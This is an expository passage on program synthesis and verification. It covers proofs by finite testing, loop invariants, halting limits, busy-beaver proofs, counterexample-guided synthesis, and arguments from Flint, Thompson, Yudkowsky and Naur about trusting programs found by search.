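The researchers also obtained a proof for one problem, the finite-field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third put the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify. That result therefore no longer depends on trusting AlphaEvolve's scorer, although a proof can still be inadequate if its formal specification leaves out something that people wanted.

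## Proving that a found program is correct

Passing a few tests usually proves nothing about other inputs. For short expressions in the squaring grammar, however, seven tests are a proof.

### Where seven tests are enough

An expression with at most five operators has at most six leaves. Adding or subtracting two polynomials never raises the highest power of x, and multiplying them adds their highest powers, so such an expression can't contain a power above x⁶.

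The difference d(x) between a candidate's polynomial and x² also has no power above the sixth. Wherever the candidate agrees with `x*x`, d is zero, and a polynomial that is zero at a has (x − a) as a factor. If the two agree on seven different inputs, d is divisible by the product of seven such factors, which has degree seven. Since d has no power above the sixth, it must be zero everywhere. A candidate that is right on any seven different inputs therefore squares every integer.

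A computer can run all 691,790 expressions on the inputs 0 to 6 and keep one that passes. This avoids the small risk of error that remained after 348 random examples, regardless of how the search found the candidate.

One extra grammar rule destroys the argument:

```
E → if x = 1000 then 0 else E
```

The grammar now contains `if x = 1000 then 0 else x*x`, which is wrong only at 1000. It passes every test set that omits 1000, even one with a billion inputs. Testing 1000 as well would restore the proof, because the candidates are still polynomials everywhere else. But if the rule allows any number in place of 1000, no finite set of tests is enough, because some candidate's exception will always lie outside the set. Ordinary programming languages such as Python allow exceptions like this. The exception is easy to see in the code, so a proof has to use the code as well as the outputs.

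### A proof for a loop

This program squares a non-negative integer n without multiplying n by itself:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i != n:
    s = s + 2*i + 1
    i = i + 1
return s
```

The program adds up the first n odd numbers. For n = 4, it computes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Seven tests wouldn't prove it correct, because the number of passes through the loop depends on n, and a short loop can compute functions that aren't polynomials. For instance, changing the first line inside the loop to `s = s + s + 1` makes the program return 2ⁿ − 1.

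The proof uses the loop invariant s = i² and has four steps:

1. Before the first pass, s and i are both 0, and 0 = 0².
2. If s = i² before a pass, the pass changes s to i² + 2i + 1, which is (i + 1)². It then adds 1 to i, so s = i² again.
3. The loop stops only when i = n. At that point, s = i² means s = n².
4. The loop does stop, because i starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time, so it reaches n after n passes.

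The last step fails for negative n because the program runs forever, so the specification must require that n is not negative.

Each step is easy once someone has the invariant, but finding it is harder. The statement s ≥ 0 is true throughout, but it is too weak to prove anything about squares. The user wants s = n², which is usually false until the loop ends. Even a true statement can fail the second step. For example, s is never 2, because 2 isn't a square. But knowing only that s is not 2 doesn't rule out s = 1 and i = 0, and from there the next pass would make s equal to 2. The stronger statement s = i² is easier to prove because it excludes that combination.

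The invariant, s = i², appears nowhere in the code. A search that tests programs by their outputs would run this loop, compare 0, 1, 4 and 9 with the examples, and keep the loop. It can do all of this without deriving the invariant.

### Why no method works for every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of a program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When given its own text, D would therefore stop exactly if it doesn't stop, which is impossible.

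Rice's theorem extends this to almost everything else about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Squaring every non-negative integer is one such property.

A method that could check whether any program squares numbers correctly would also solve Turing's problem. For any program M that takes no input, we can write a new program that takes a number n and runs M for n steps. It returns n² + 1 if M has stopped by then, and n² otherwise. The new program always finishes, and it squares every number correctly if and only if M never stops, so checking it would settle whether M stops. It resembles the program with an exception at 1000, but possibly nobody knows where its exception is or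 whether it has one.

Both theorems rule out a single method that settles every case, but it is still possible to prove a particular program correct, as the loop above shows. A checking tool that sometimes returns "unknown" can also work well in practice.

Showing that a program is wrong is easier than showing that it is right. If a program always stops but gives a wrong output for some input, testing 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find the error. If every output is right, the testing never ends, and only a proof can show that the program is correct.

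### Busy beavers

The busy beaver problem shows how far proofs about individual programs can go. It concerns Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with five states and two symbols has a table of ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry is either blank, which makes the machine halt, or an instruction that specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a state to enter. There are 2 · 2 · 5 = 20 possible instructions, so each entry has 21 options and there are 21¹⁰ machines, or about 16.7 trillion.

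S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take before halting when started on a tape of zeros. An n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for these machines, so no such algorithm exists. Individual values can still be found, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody found one that runs longer before halting, but it took until 2024 to prove that none exists. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which came from an online collaboration of mostly non-academics.

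#### How the five-state proof works

The proof checks 181,385,789 machines instead of all 16.7 trillion. It starts with an empty table of instructions, runs the machine until it reaches a missing instruction, and then branches into every way of filling that gap. If a machine loops forever after using only one instruction, the other nine never matter, so this one case covers 21⁹ complete tables. When machines differ only in the names of their states, the proof checks just one of them.

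A series of programs called deciders then tries to settle whether each machine halts. For a machine that doesn't halt, most deciders look for a set of configurations (the state, the position on the tape and the tape's contents) that includes the starting configuration, includes no halting configuration, and contains the result of every step taken from inside it. Such a set works like a loop invariant. For a machine that starts and stays in state A and keeps moving right, writing only zeros, the set could be all configurations with state A and a tape of zeros.

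All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41·10⁵¹ steps, too many to simulate one at a time. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

The collaboration wrote the proof in Coq, a proof checker since renamed Rocq. Coq checks that the enumeration and the deciders are correct, then runs them itself, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Readers who trust Coq need to check only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions, along with one widely accepted axiom. By contrast, Allen Brady, who published the four-state value in 1983, examined the last remaining machines in long printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. In July 2026, contributors finished translating the five-state proof into Lean, another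 proof checker, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). They did much of the translation with Claude.

#### The six-state machines that resist

With six states, the same kind of enumeration contains about 33 billion machines. BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 as undecided on 30 October 2026, down from 1,416 eleven months earlier. The list counts machines as one if settling one of them would settle the others. Counted separately, 1,303 machines are undecided, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

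Some of the remaining machines may be very hard to settle. The best known is Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on a sequence of numbers that starts with 8. An even number n is followed by 3n/2, and an odd number n by (3n − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra runs forever if and only if the sequence never accumulates more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

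Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and the even ones already have a huge lead. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimated probability of halting of about 1 in 10^224,394,395. Nobody has proved whether the machine halts, and its rule resembles the Collatz problem, which mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. The estimate treats the sequence as if it were random. For some other machines, poor models of this kind have predicted that the machine is certain to halt, even though a proof shows that it runs forever.

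A precise description of what a machine does may not settle whether it halts. A system that Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built around the language model Gemini found compact rules for 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean, according to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026). The rules cover many steps at once, but it is still unknown whether the 11 machines halt.

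Simulation can't show that a machine halts if it halts very late, either. The current record for six-state machines is a tower of powers of ten whose height is itself such a tower.

With more states, a machine can encode open problems. A 25-state machine halts exactly if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. A 748-state machine halts exactly if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if ZF is consistent, it can't prove the value of S(748).

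### Letting a solver look for errors

Most programs that people want to check don't encode open problems, and software can often determine automatically whether they are correct. It searches for an input on which the program violates its specification, rather than proving directly that the program meets it. An SMT solver, the kind of tool that fills the holes in constraint-based synthesis, can do this search. It takes the program and the specification as logical formulas and looks for values that make the specification false.

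Błądek, Krawiec and Swan, in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, give an example in which the task is to return the larger of two integers. The candidate has the comparison backwards, returning `x` if y ≥ x and `y` otherwise. The solver returns the counterexample x = −1, y = 0, for which the candidate outputs −1 instead of 0. Once the comparison is corrected, the solver reports that no counterexample exists, which proves the program correct for every pair of integers. The solver works by reasoning about the formulas, without running the program.

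How well this works depends on the operations in the program. Some methods always reach an answer when the formulas use only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, although they can be slow. If the formulas multiply integer variables together, no method can handle every case, because Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution. The solver may return "unknown" for such formulas, as it also does when it runs out of time or memory.

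#### Loops up to a limit

The solver can't turn a loop into an ordinary formula if the number of passes is unlimited. Bounded checking therefore copies the loop's body a fixed number of times and considers only inputs that need no more passes than that.

A program to find the largest number in a list might start with `best = 0`, go through the list and replace `best` whenever it meets a larger number. With a bound of one element, a solver can find the counterexample [−1], for which the program returns 0. The programmer can fix this by starting with the list's first element. Checking the new program with a bound of five elements covers infinitely many lists, because the numbers in them can be anything, but it would miss an error that occurs only in lists of six or more elements. For the odd-number loop, a bound of five covers only the inputs 0 to 5, which is no better than six tests.

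To go beyond the bound, the solver needs an invariant. Given the invariant s = i², it can check the second step of the proof by looking for values of s and i with s = i² but s + 2i + 1 ≠ (i + 1)². No such values exist, so the step holds. Other software can search for invariants, but by Rice's theorem, no such search can succeed for every correct program.

#### Comparing two programs

A specification can also be another program. Equivalence checking then looks for an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Superoptimizers, which search for the fastest machine code that does the same job as a given piece of code, depend on this check. According to Le Goues, the early ones tried instruction sequences in order of length, and their designers checked the results with test cases and by hand.

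The average of two numbers shows why tests are risky here. Suppose x and y are non-negative 32-bit integers, and the program should return their average, rounded down. The obvious code is `(x + y) / 2`. When the sum reaches 2³², however, it no longer fits in 32 bits and the computer drops the top bit. The average of 2³¹ and 2³¹ then comes out as 0. Tests with small numbers would never reveal this. A search might instead find

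```
(x & y) + ((x ^ y) >> 1)
```

where `&` keeps the bits that both numbers have, `^` keeps the bits that exactly one of them has, and `>> 1` halves the result, rounding down. This is correct for every pair, because a bit that both numbers have counts twice in their sum, so x + y = 2·(x & y) + (x ^ y). There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, and testing them at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. An equivalence checker can instead express each output bit as a logical formula of the input bits and look for a setting that makes the two programs differ. The reference program has to use more than 32 bits for the sum, or the checker would compare the new code with the faulty version.

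Denali, a superoptimizer from 2002, takes a different approach. It starts with the code to improve and repeatedly applies rules about which expressions are equal, such as that multiplying by 8 is the same as shifting a number three bits to the left. It stores the equal versions in a graph that shares their common parts, then looks for the fastest way to compute the result. This is a form of deductive synthesis, so none of the versions needs a separate test. But Denali handles only short sequences of instructions without loops, and it can find only improvements that follow from its rules.

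### Learning from counterexamples

On the Excel help forum, each row that broke the expert's program told him what to fix. Counterexample-guided synthesis automates this exchange by combining a search with a verifier, a tool that checks a candidate against the full specification. It has four steps:

1. The search finds a candidate that fits all the examples so far.
2. The verifier looks for an input on which the candidate violates the specification.
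3. If it proves that there is none, the search returns the candidate.
4. If it finds one, the search adds that input and its correct output to the examples and goes back to step 1.

For squaring, the odd-number loop can serve as the specification. Suppose the search starts with the examples 0→0, 1→1 and 2→4 and proposes the overfitting formula `x*((x−1)*(x−1)+1)`. The invariant proves that the loop returns x², so the verifier looks for a non-negative x where the formula differs from x². The difference is x(x−1)(x−2), which is first nonzero at x = 3. The formula returns 15 there, while the loop returns 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. With 3→9 added as a fourth example, the search rejects the formula. If it then proposes `x*x`, the verifier accepts that program because the difference is zero for every x.

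A shortest-first search can start without any examples. It would first propose `x`, which fails at 2, and then `x+x`, which fits 2→4 but fails at 1. The next candidate that fits both examples is `x*x`.

Alur and colleagues show a similar run for the larger of two integers, with a logical specification instead of a reference program.

| Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | Candidate's output | Correct output |
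|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| `y` | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| `1` | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| `x+y` | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then `y` else `x` | none | | |

Four examples are enough here because each one exposes an error in the current candidate. The verifier's final check, not the examples alone, proves that the last candidate is correct.

A counterexample from the solver is only an input, so the search still needs the correct output. If there is a reference program, the computer can run it to get that output. If there is a logical specification instead, Le Goues suggests asking the solver for the correct output too. This works if the specification allows only one correct output. If it requires only that the output be positive, a test that expects 7 would wrongly reject a program that returns 8. In such cases, Błądek and colleagues store the input without an output and have the solver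 check each new candidate on it, which is much slower than running a test.

#### What the loop guarantees

If the verifier makes no mistakes, any program the loop returns is correct on every input the specification covers, but this does not guarantee that the loop returns one. Jha and Seshia (2017) point out in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that the loop always ends when the number of candidates is finite, since each counterexample rules out at least the candidate that produced it.

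For expressions with up to five operators, the limit is much lower than 691,790 rounds. Each counterexample is a new input, because the candidate was right on all the earlier ones. Any candidate that fits seven different inputs must square every integer correctly. The loop therefore needs at most seven counterexamples, or four if it starts with three examples.

Other program spaces require far more counterexamples. Jha and Seshia prove that the number can't in general be lower than the teaching dimension. This is the number of examples that a teacher who knows the target program would need, in the hardest case, to distinguish it from every other program in the space. For all Boolean functions of seven inputs, the teaching dimension is 128, because two functions can differ in any single row of the truth table and so the teacher must show every row. They also prove that the synthesis problem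 is NP-hard even for finite domains, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently.

The loop may never end if there are infinitely many candidates. A search through polynomials in an unlucky order could, after every counterexample, find a new formula that fits all the examples so far but is still wrong. Trying the shortest candidates first prevents this if the space contains a correct program and the verifier always reaches an answer, because only finitely many candidates are shorter than the correct one. If the space contains no correct program, as when searching polynomials for the absolute value function, the loop can run forever.

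Jha and Seshia compared verifiers that return any counterexample with verifiers that always return the smallest one. For infinite spaces, the smallest counterexamples don't let the loop find any programs it couldn't find with arbitrary ones, although they may make a particular search faster.

#### When the verifier is the slow part

In the benchmarks of Alur and colleagues, the difficulty was always the number of candidates, not checking them. But the benchmarks included only programs without loops, in kinds of arithmetic and logic that solvers handle well. The odd-number loop above could serve as a specification only because somebody had already found its invariant. Without that invariant, the verifier could have refuted the overfitting formula by running the loop at 3, but it couldn't have proved `x*x` correct. If the candidates also contain loops, each may need its own invariant.

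Running a candidate on the stored examples before calling the verifier saves a lot of work, as in the search that sent only five of about 200 expressions to the solver. But Błądek and colleagues found that it can cause problems in genetic programming, which depends on gradual improvement. Early on, there are few counterexamples, so the score barely distinguishes one program from another. If the verifier receives only programs that pass every test, one difficult counterexample can stall the search for many generations, during which it collects no new counterexamples. Błądek's group therefore added a setting that lets the verifier check programs that pass only a certain share of the tests. This produces counterexamples sooner but needs more solver calls.

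### When the user is the verifier

People usually provide examples because they have no formal specification, and without one, a solver has nothing to check a candidate program against. In *Synthesis with Abstract Examples*, Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav let the user check the candidate instead, using patterns that each cover many inputs.

In one example, a man uses Excel's Flash Fill to write messages to his colleagues, each beginning with "Hi" and the person's name. The first name on the list is Diane. Flash Fill produces a program that writes "H" followed by the second letter of the name. This gives "Hi" for Diane, but not for a colleague whose name has a different second letter. The mistake is easy to miss in a long column of messages.

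Their system would show him the rule as a pattern, in which any name made of a first letter, a second letter and a remainder gives a message that begins with "H" and that second letter. He can see that this is wrong and give a name for which it fails. The system then looks for another program and shows him its pattern, in which every message begins with "Hi". Once he has accepted patterns that cover every possible input, the program is correct on every input, provided he read the patterns correctly. On their most challenging set of tasks, users would see three patterns on average before rejecting a wrong program.

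The method works best when a few patterns describe the whole program. For a program that multiplies two digits, one pattern can cover 1 times any digit, but the user would have to confirm 9 times 2, 9 times 3 and many other products one by one.

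## Why a program found by search comes without an explanation

Suppose a user who needs to count days supplies the examples 1→365, 2→730, 3→1,095 and 4→1,461, and a search returns this program:

```
1461*y // 4
```

The symbol `//` means division rounded down, and the program fits all four examples. A person who had written it would know at least three things that aren't in the code.

A program found by search comes with no statement of what it is for. Perhaps the user wants the number of days in the first y years from 1 January 1901. For y = 200, the program returns 73,050, which is one day too many in the Gregorian calendar, because 2100 won't be a leap year. But the Julian calendar has a leap year every four years without exception, so 73,050 is correct for a user who works with Julian dates. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether that output is an error.

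The author would also know why the program works. Four years that include one leap year have 1,461 days, so dividing by four gives an average of 365¼ days a year, and rounding down leaves out the extra day until the fourth year is over.

An explanation also has to cover what the program's parts stand for, and under what conditions. In this program, the fourth year of the count has to be a leap year, as it is when the count starts in 1901. If the count started in 1903, the first two years would have 731 days, because 1904 is a leap year, but the program would still return 730.

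The formula `365*y + y//4` gives the same output for every y and is easier to explain, since `365*y` counts the ordinary days and `y//4` the leap days. But it has three operators rather than two, so a shortest-first search returns the other formula. A bottom-up search that keeps one expression for each pattern of outputs would discard the clearer formula as a duplicate.

### Flint's argument

Alex Flint argues in *Search versus design* (2020), an essay about trust in machine learning, that search normally loses this kind of knowledge. His argument has four steps:

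1. People who design something build it together with an account of how it works. A programmer writes some code, moves part of it into a function with a one-sentence description, and can then use the function without remembering its details. Flint calls the first activity construction and the second factorization. The account has to be both simple and accurate.
2. Search constructs and evaluates candidates but never factorizes them. It selects on performance, which doesn't depend on whether anybody can explain the candidate.
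3. Most candidates that perform well have no simple and accurate account, so a search that doesn't select for one will rarely return a candidate that has one.
4. Without such an account, people can establish trust only by testing the result from outside, and Flint thinks this is appropriate only for simple things.

Flint calls a simple account of a thing "accurate" if someone who treats the thing as though it were that simple won't be harmed or surprised. The parts of the thing need simple accounts too. A car divides into an engine, a transmission and other parts that each have one, and the engine divides further. A neural network that tells dogs from cats has a very simple account as a whole (a picture goes in, a label comes out), but nobody can divide it into parts that have their own simple accounts.

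Flint's main example is a neural network trained to sort lists of integers. The conditions are ideal because the trainer knows exactly what a sorted list is and can generate unlimited examples. Even if the network sorted every test list correctly, Flint wouldn't use it where a single wrong output would kill people, since any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and the network may fail beyond them. He would first go through the network layer by layer, write down what each piece does, and build up an understanding of the whole that he could verify.

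One could reasonably object that no system should let a single bad sort kill people, no matter who or what does the sorting. Tests can also show more than the example suggests. If the network sorts three million new random lists without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on lists drawn the same way is below one in a million. But this result doesn't cover lists longer than any in the sample.

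Flint's claim that most candidate programs are tangled has less support than the rest of his argument. He asks readers to imagine going through every valid Python program, and nearly all of these would plausibly be tangled. But a search rarely draws from all valid programs with equal probability. Gulwani's spreadsheet tool, for instance, could choose only from programs in his own small language. Flint measures simplicity by the concepts a reader already has, so simple explanations are more common for programs in a language built from familiar operations.

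Natural selection also works by trial and error, yet people can partly understand what an animal's bones, muscles and gut do. Flint accepts that evolution favours separable parts to some extent, and attributes this to the limited information a genome can store. Understanding is much harder at a finer level, as drug development shows.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Selection on performance alone can produce much stranger results. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes an experiment he presented at a conference in 1996. He used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. The task was to make 100 cells distinguish between tones of about 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

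The circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacted in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone took about 200,000 times as long. According to Thompson, many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, which allows about 10^542 different strings. The search started with 50 random ones and worked as follows:

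1. The computer loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each kind, in random order.
2. It scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places with offspring of high scorers, changing 2.7 bits in each on average.

Nothing else affected selection. An earlier scorer, which only checked whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, had failed because it didn't reward small improvements.

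The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, the circuit appeared to work perfectly. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones.

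#### Cells that seemed unconnected

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He also held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept them constant if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that he couldn't hold constant without making the circuit worse.

Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. In one case, holding a cell's function fixed badly impaired the circuit even though no other cell used the result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

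The chip's makers intended each cell to output a clean 0 or 1. The search had no such restriction, so it could use any behaviour of the transistors, including behaviour that depends on temperature. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of temperatures that had occurred during the experiment, about ten degrees centred on 31°C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, brief wrong pulses appeared in the output.

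Thompson also suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same type, since no two are exactly alike. In this paper he ran a milder test, moving circuits to a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

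#### What the circuit is evidence for

Nobody knew why this circuit worked, even though everyone involved knew what it was for. Thompson had to find the conditions under which it worked by experiment, because a wiring diagram doesn't show that room temperature matters.

Thompson's explanation of why engineers don't build such circuits resembles Flint's idea of factorization. Engineers divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how those parts affect each other, and repeat this at higher levels. But Thompson sees these restrictions as a drawback because they rule out most possible circuits, including efficient ones like his.

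Thompson's analysis didn't find a simple explanation of the circuit, but one may still exist. The circuit is also an extreme case, because a Python program found by search runs on hardware that engineers designed to suppress such physical effects, so it would hardly ever depend on them.

### *Artificial Addition*

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *Artificial Addition* (2007), a parable about trying to build something without understanding it. People in the parable can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Experts built their calculators by typing in a huge table of sums by hand, but the table only covers numbers from zero to one hundred, so two hundred plus two hundred gives an error. Philosophers argue about whether machines can really add, and the best experts expect it to take at least a century for a machine to match a twelve-year-old.

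An addition table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 100 has 10,201 entries, and one for every pair of 32-bit numbers would need 2⁶⁴. A real calculator uses a rule for adding one column of binary digits and a carry. The rule has only eight cases, and repeating it for each column adds numbers of any length. The people in the parable have many answers but don't know the reason behind them, so the typists have more work to do for each new range of numbers.

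Yudkowsky concludes that when the basic problem is ignorance, clever ways around it fail for reasons people can't see in advance. One scheme he dismisses is a machine that reads ordinary language and downloads millions of statements about arithmetic from the internet.

Critics have since pointed out that large language models learned from roughly that kind of material and can do arithmetic and much else. Thompson's circuit was an earlier counterexample, and program synthesis regularly produces small ones. A search given the eight cases of the column rule as examples could find logical formulas for the digit and the carry while the people running it understood addition no better than before.

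Defenders of the parable reply that it is about understanding. The people in it could already add, because evolution had given them the ability without the explanation, and a language model that adds correctly doesn't explain addition either. This defence is reasonable, but those who make it have to give up the prediction that ways around ignorance don't work. They sometimes produce a working program without reducing people's ignorance.

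### Programs written by people

Flint's contrast between search and design assumes that designers leave behind an account that others can use. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, held that they can't, at least not in writing. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

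A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part of the code corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. The programmer can also see how best to change the program when people's needs change. Naur thought this ability depends on recognizing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules.

His main evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language on another computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group. In several major cases, it still proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's structure and that ignored existing facilities, which the documentation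 discussed at length. The first group spotted the mistakes at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the design.

Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it useless.

Naur's other case is an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it for years and needed little beyond the annotated code. Those who ran it at individual sites had full documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could solve easily.

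Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and usually preferred to let a new team write a new program.

Two anecdotes are limited evidence for that conclusion. They show that capable programmers missed things in good documentation, but not that nobody could have found them. In the same paper, Naur complains that nobody has properly tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but his own view had not been tested that way either.

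Even so, the compiler is an awkward case for Flint, because its designers had provided a clear structure and a written explanation of it. Designers can also explain something wrongly. While Flint was writing a small tool to set up cloud-computing projects, he took an error code to mean that his login had failed, as it usually does. He found by experimenting that the project he was asking about didn't exist yet.

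If Naur is right, a program's text normally lacks its explanation. The second compiler group could ask the first for that explanation, but Thompson had nobody to ask. Naur's remedy is for new programmers to work alongside people who already have the theory. With a program found by search, the user can still explain what it is for, but somebody has to work out the reasons and conditions for the first time.

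### Trust without understanding

People can trust a program because of a proof, whether or not they understand the program, and Flint's own example, sorting, shows how. Flint skips this option and goes straight from the lack of an explanation to testing from outside.

A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of steps that each compare the numbers in two given positions and swap them if the larger comes first. Suppose a search finds a network for lists of ten numbers, and nobody can see a pattern in its steps. A computer can still prove the network correct by running it on all 1,024 lists of ten 0s and 1s.

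To see why, suppose the network sometimes leaves a larger number a in front of a smaller number b. Replace every number in that input that is at least a with 1, and every smaller one with 0. Each step then moves the 1s and 0s just as it moved the original numbers, so the network leaves a 1 in front of a 0. A network that passes all 1,024 tests therefore sorts any ten numbers. To trust it, a person has to understand this argument but doesn't have to understand how the network works.

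The seven tests that prove a short polynomial squares every integer work the same way. In both cases, people know enough about the whole hypothesis space to trust whatever the search returns. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research programme, recommends something similar for advanced AI. It argues that testing what a search finds is essential but insufficient, and that engineers also need to understand how the search works and why it should produce only satisfactory solutions.

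A proof covers only what the specification includes. One can easily prove that `1461*y // 4` equals `365*y + y//4` for every y, but both formulas still wrongly count 2100 as a leap year. A proof also depends on an accurate model of the machine. A proof about Thompson's circuit that treated its cells as ideal logic gates would have assumed that the unconnected cells had no effect, but on the real chip they did. Nobody has a formal specification for telling dogs from cats, so a program that does this can't be proved correct.

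### Names and comments from a language model

A language model can supply much of what the one-line program lacks. If a user asks it to count days, it might write:

```
def days_since_1901(years):
    # every four-year cycle has 1461 days
    return 1461*years // 4
```

The model learned from code written by people, who name their functions and explain their tricks. It can also divide a long program into small functions with descriptions, much as Flint's programmer does. This makes his distinction between search and design less clear.

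But the comment is false for the cycle from 2097 to 2100, which will have only 1,460 days. Python ignores comments, so the program would produce the same outputs with a true comment, a false comment or no comment, and a search that selects programs by their outputs gives no advantage to those with true comments.

Comments are probably most reliable when the code uses a standard technique that people have often explained. They probably become less reliable as an evolutionary search repeatedly edits a program, because an edit can replace a formula and leave the old comment above it.

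A name can also describe what the user wanted instead of what the code does. A model might well call the slash-counting program `in_pictures_folder`. Someone who read only the name would think the program checked for the pictures folder.

### Who judges the account

Flint proposes to automate design, so that a computer builds a program and its explanation together, piece by piece. He doesn't have a method, and finds factorization the most mysterious part. With existing tools, the obvious approach would be to search for programs paired with explanations and score both. Tests can score the program, but scoring the explanation requires a judge that can recognize whether it is simple and true.

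Simplicity may be manageable. Flint suggests measuring the length of the shortest description in terms of concepts the reader already has.

It is hard to check whether an explanation of a program is true. A computer could check whether the explanation predicts the program's outputs, but an explanation can do that and still be wrong about how the program works. For example, a loop can square n by adding the first n odd numbers. The explanation "it multiplies n by itself" predicts every output for non-negative n, but someone who believed it would expect 9 for an input of −3, and the loop would run forever.

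In practice, the predictions are often imperfect too. In an experiment that Flint reviews, Mike Wu and others trained neural networks for medical diagnosis so that a small decision tree would give nearly the same answers. On one task, the tree and the network agreed on about 85% to 90% of the test cases. Flint was disappointed because the tree didn't describe what happened inside the network and didn't help when the two disagreed.

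People could judge the explanations instead, but a search that selected for their approval would favour convincing explanations, including false ones. Cynthia Rudin, whose work Flint also discusses, similarly complains that systems that explain a finished model may be better at persuading people than at describing the model.

Rudin would rather search only among models that people can read directly, such as short lists of if-then rules. She argues that many models usually perform almost equally well on a finite dataset, and that at least one of them is likely to be readable. The two formulas for counting days are a small example, although a search would have to prefer readable formulas to short ones to find the more readable one. Flint objects that this limits people to things they can understand on sight, like a hammer, and excludes things that are easy to understand with a manual, like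 a 3D printer.

Proof checkers already verify formal proofs reliably. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof seems or whether a person or a search produced it. But a checker doesn't test for simplicity, so it accepts the almost 7,000-line proof about the Turing machine Skelet #17 just as it would accept the four-step proof for the odd-number loop.

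## Recovering an explanation afterwards

People can sometimes work out why a program works after a search has found it. Mathematicians did this with a program that AlphaEvolve wrote for a problem about permutations, the possible orderings of a list. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky et al., 2026) contains the mathematics. Williamson, one of the mathematicians, also tells the story in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), his notes for a public lecture.

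### The hypercube problem

The orderings of the numbers 0 to n − 1 form a network in which two orderings are linked if swapping two numbers turns one into the other. With four numbers, there are 24 orderings. Four of them, 0123, 1023, 0132 and 1032, form a square, because they come from swapping the first pair, the last pair, both or neither. Three such independent swaps form a cube, and d of them form a hypercube of dimension d, which has 2^d corners. The group wanted to find the largest hypercube in this network. Swapping separate pairs gives a dimension of only n/2, but larger hypercubes exist. With four numbers, 16 of the 24 orderings form a hypercube of dimension 4.

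They looked for hypercubes that are *intervals*. Two numbers in an ordering form an inversion if the larger one comes first. An interval contains every ordering that one can pass through between a bottom ordering and a top ordering, using only swaps that increase the number of inversions. These two orderings determine the interval, so the search only has to find them. A computer can quickly calculate a score for the pair, called the d-invariant, which equals the dimension if the interval is a hypercube.

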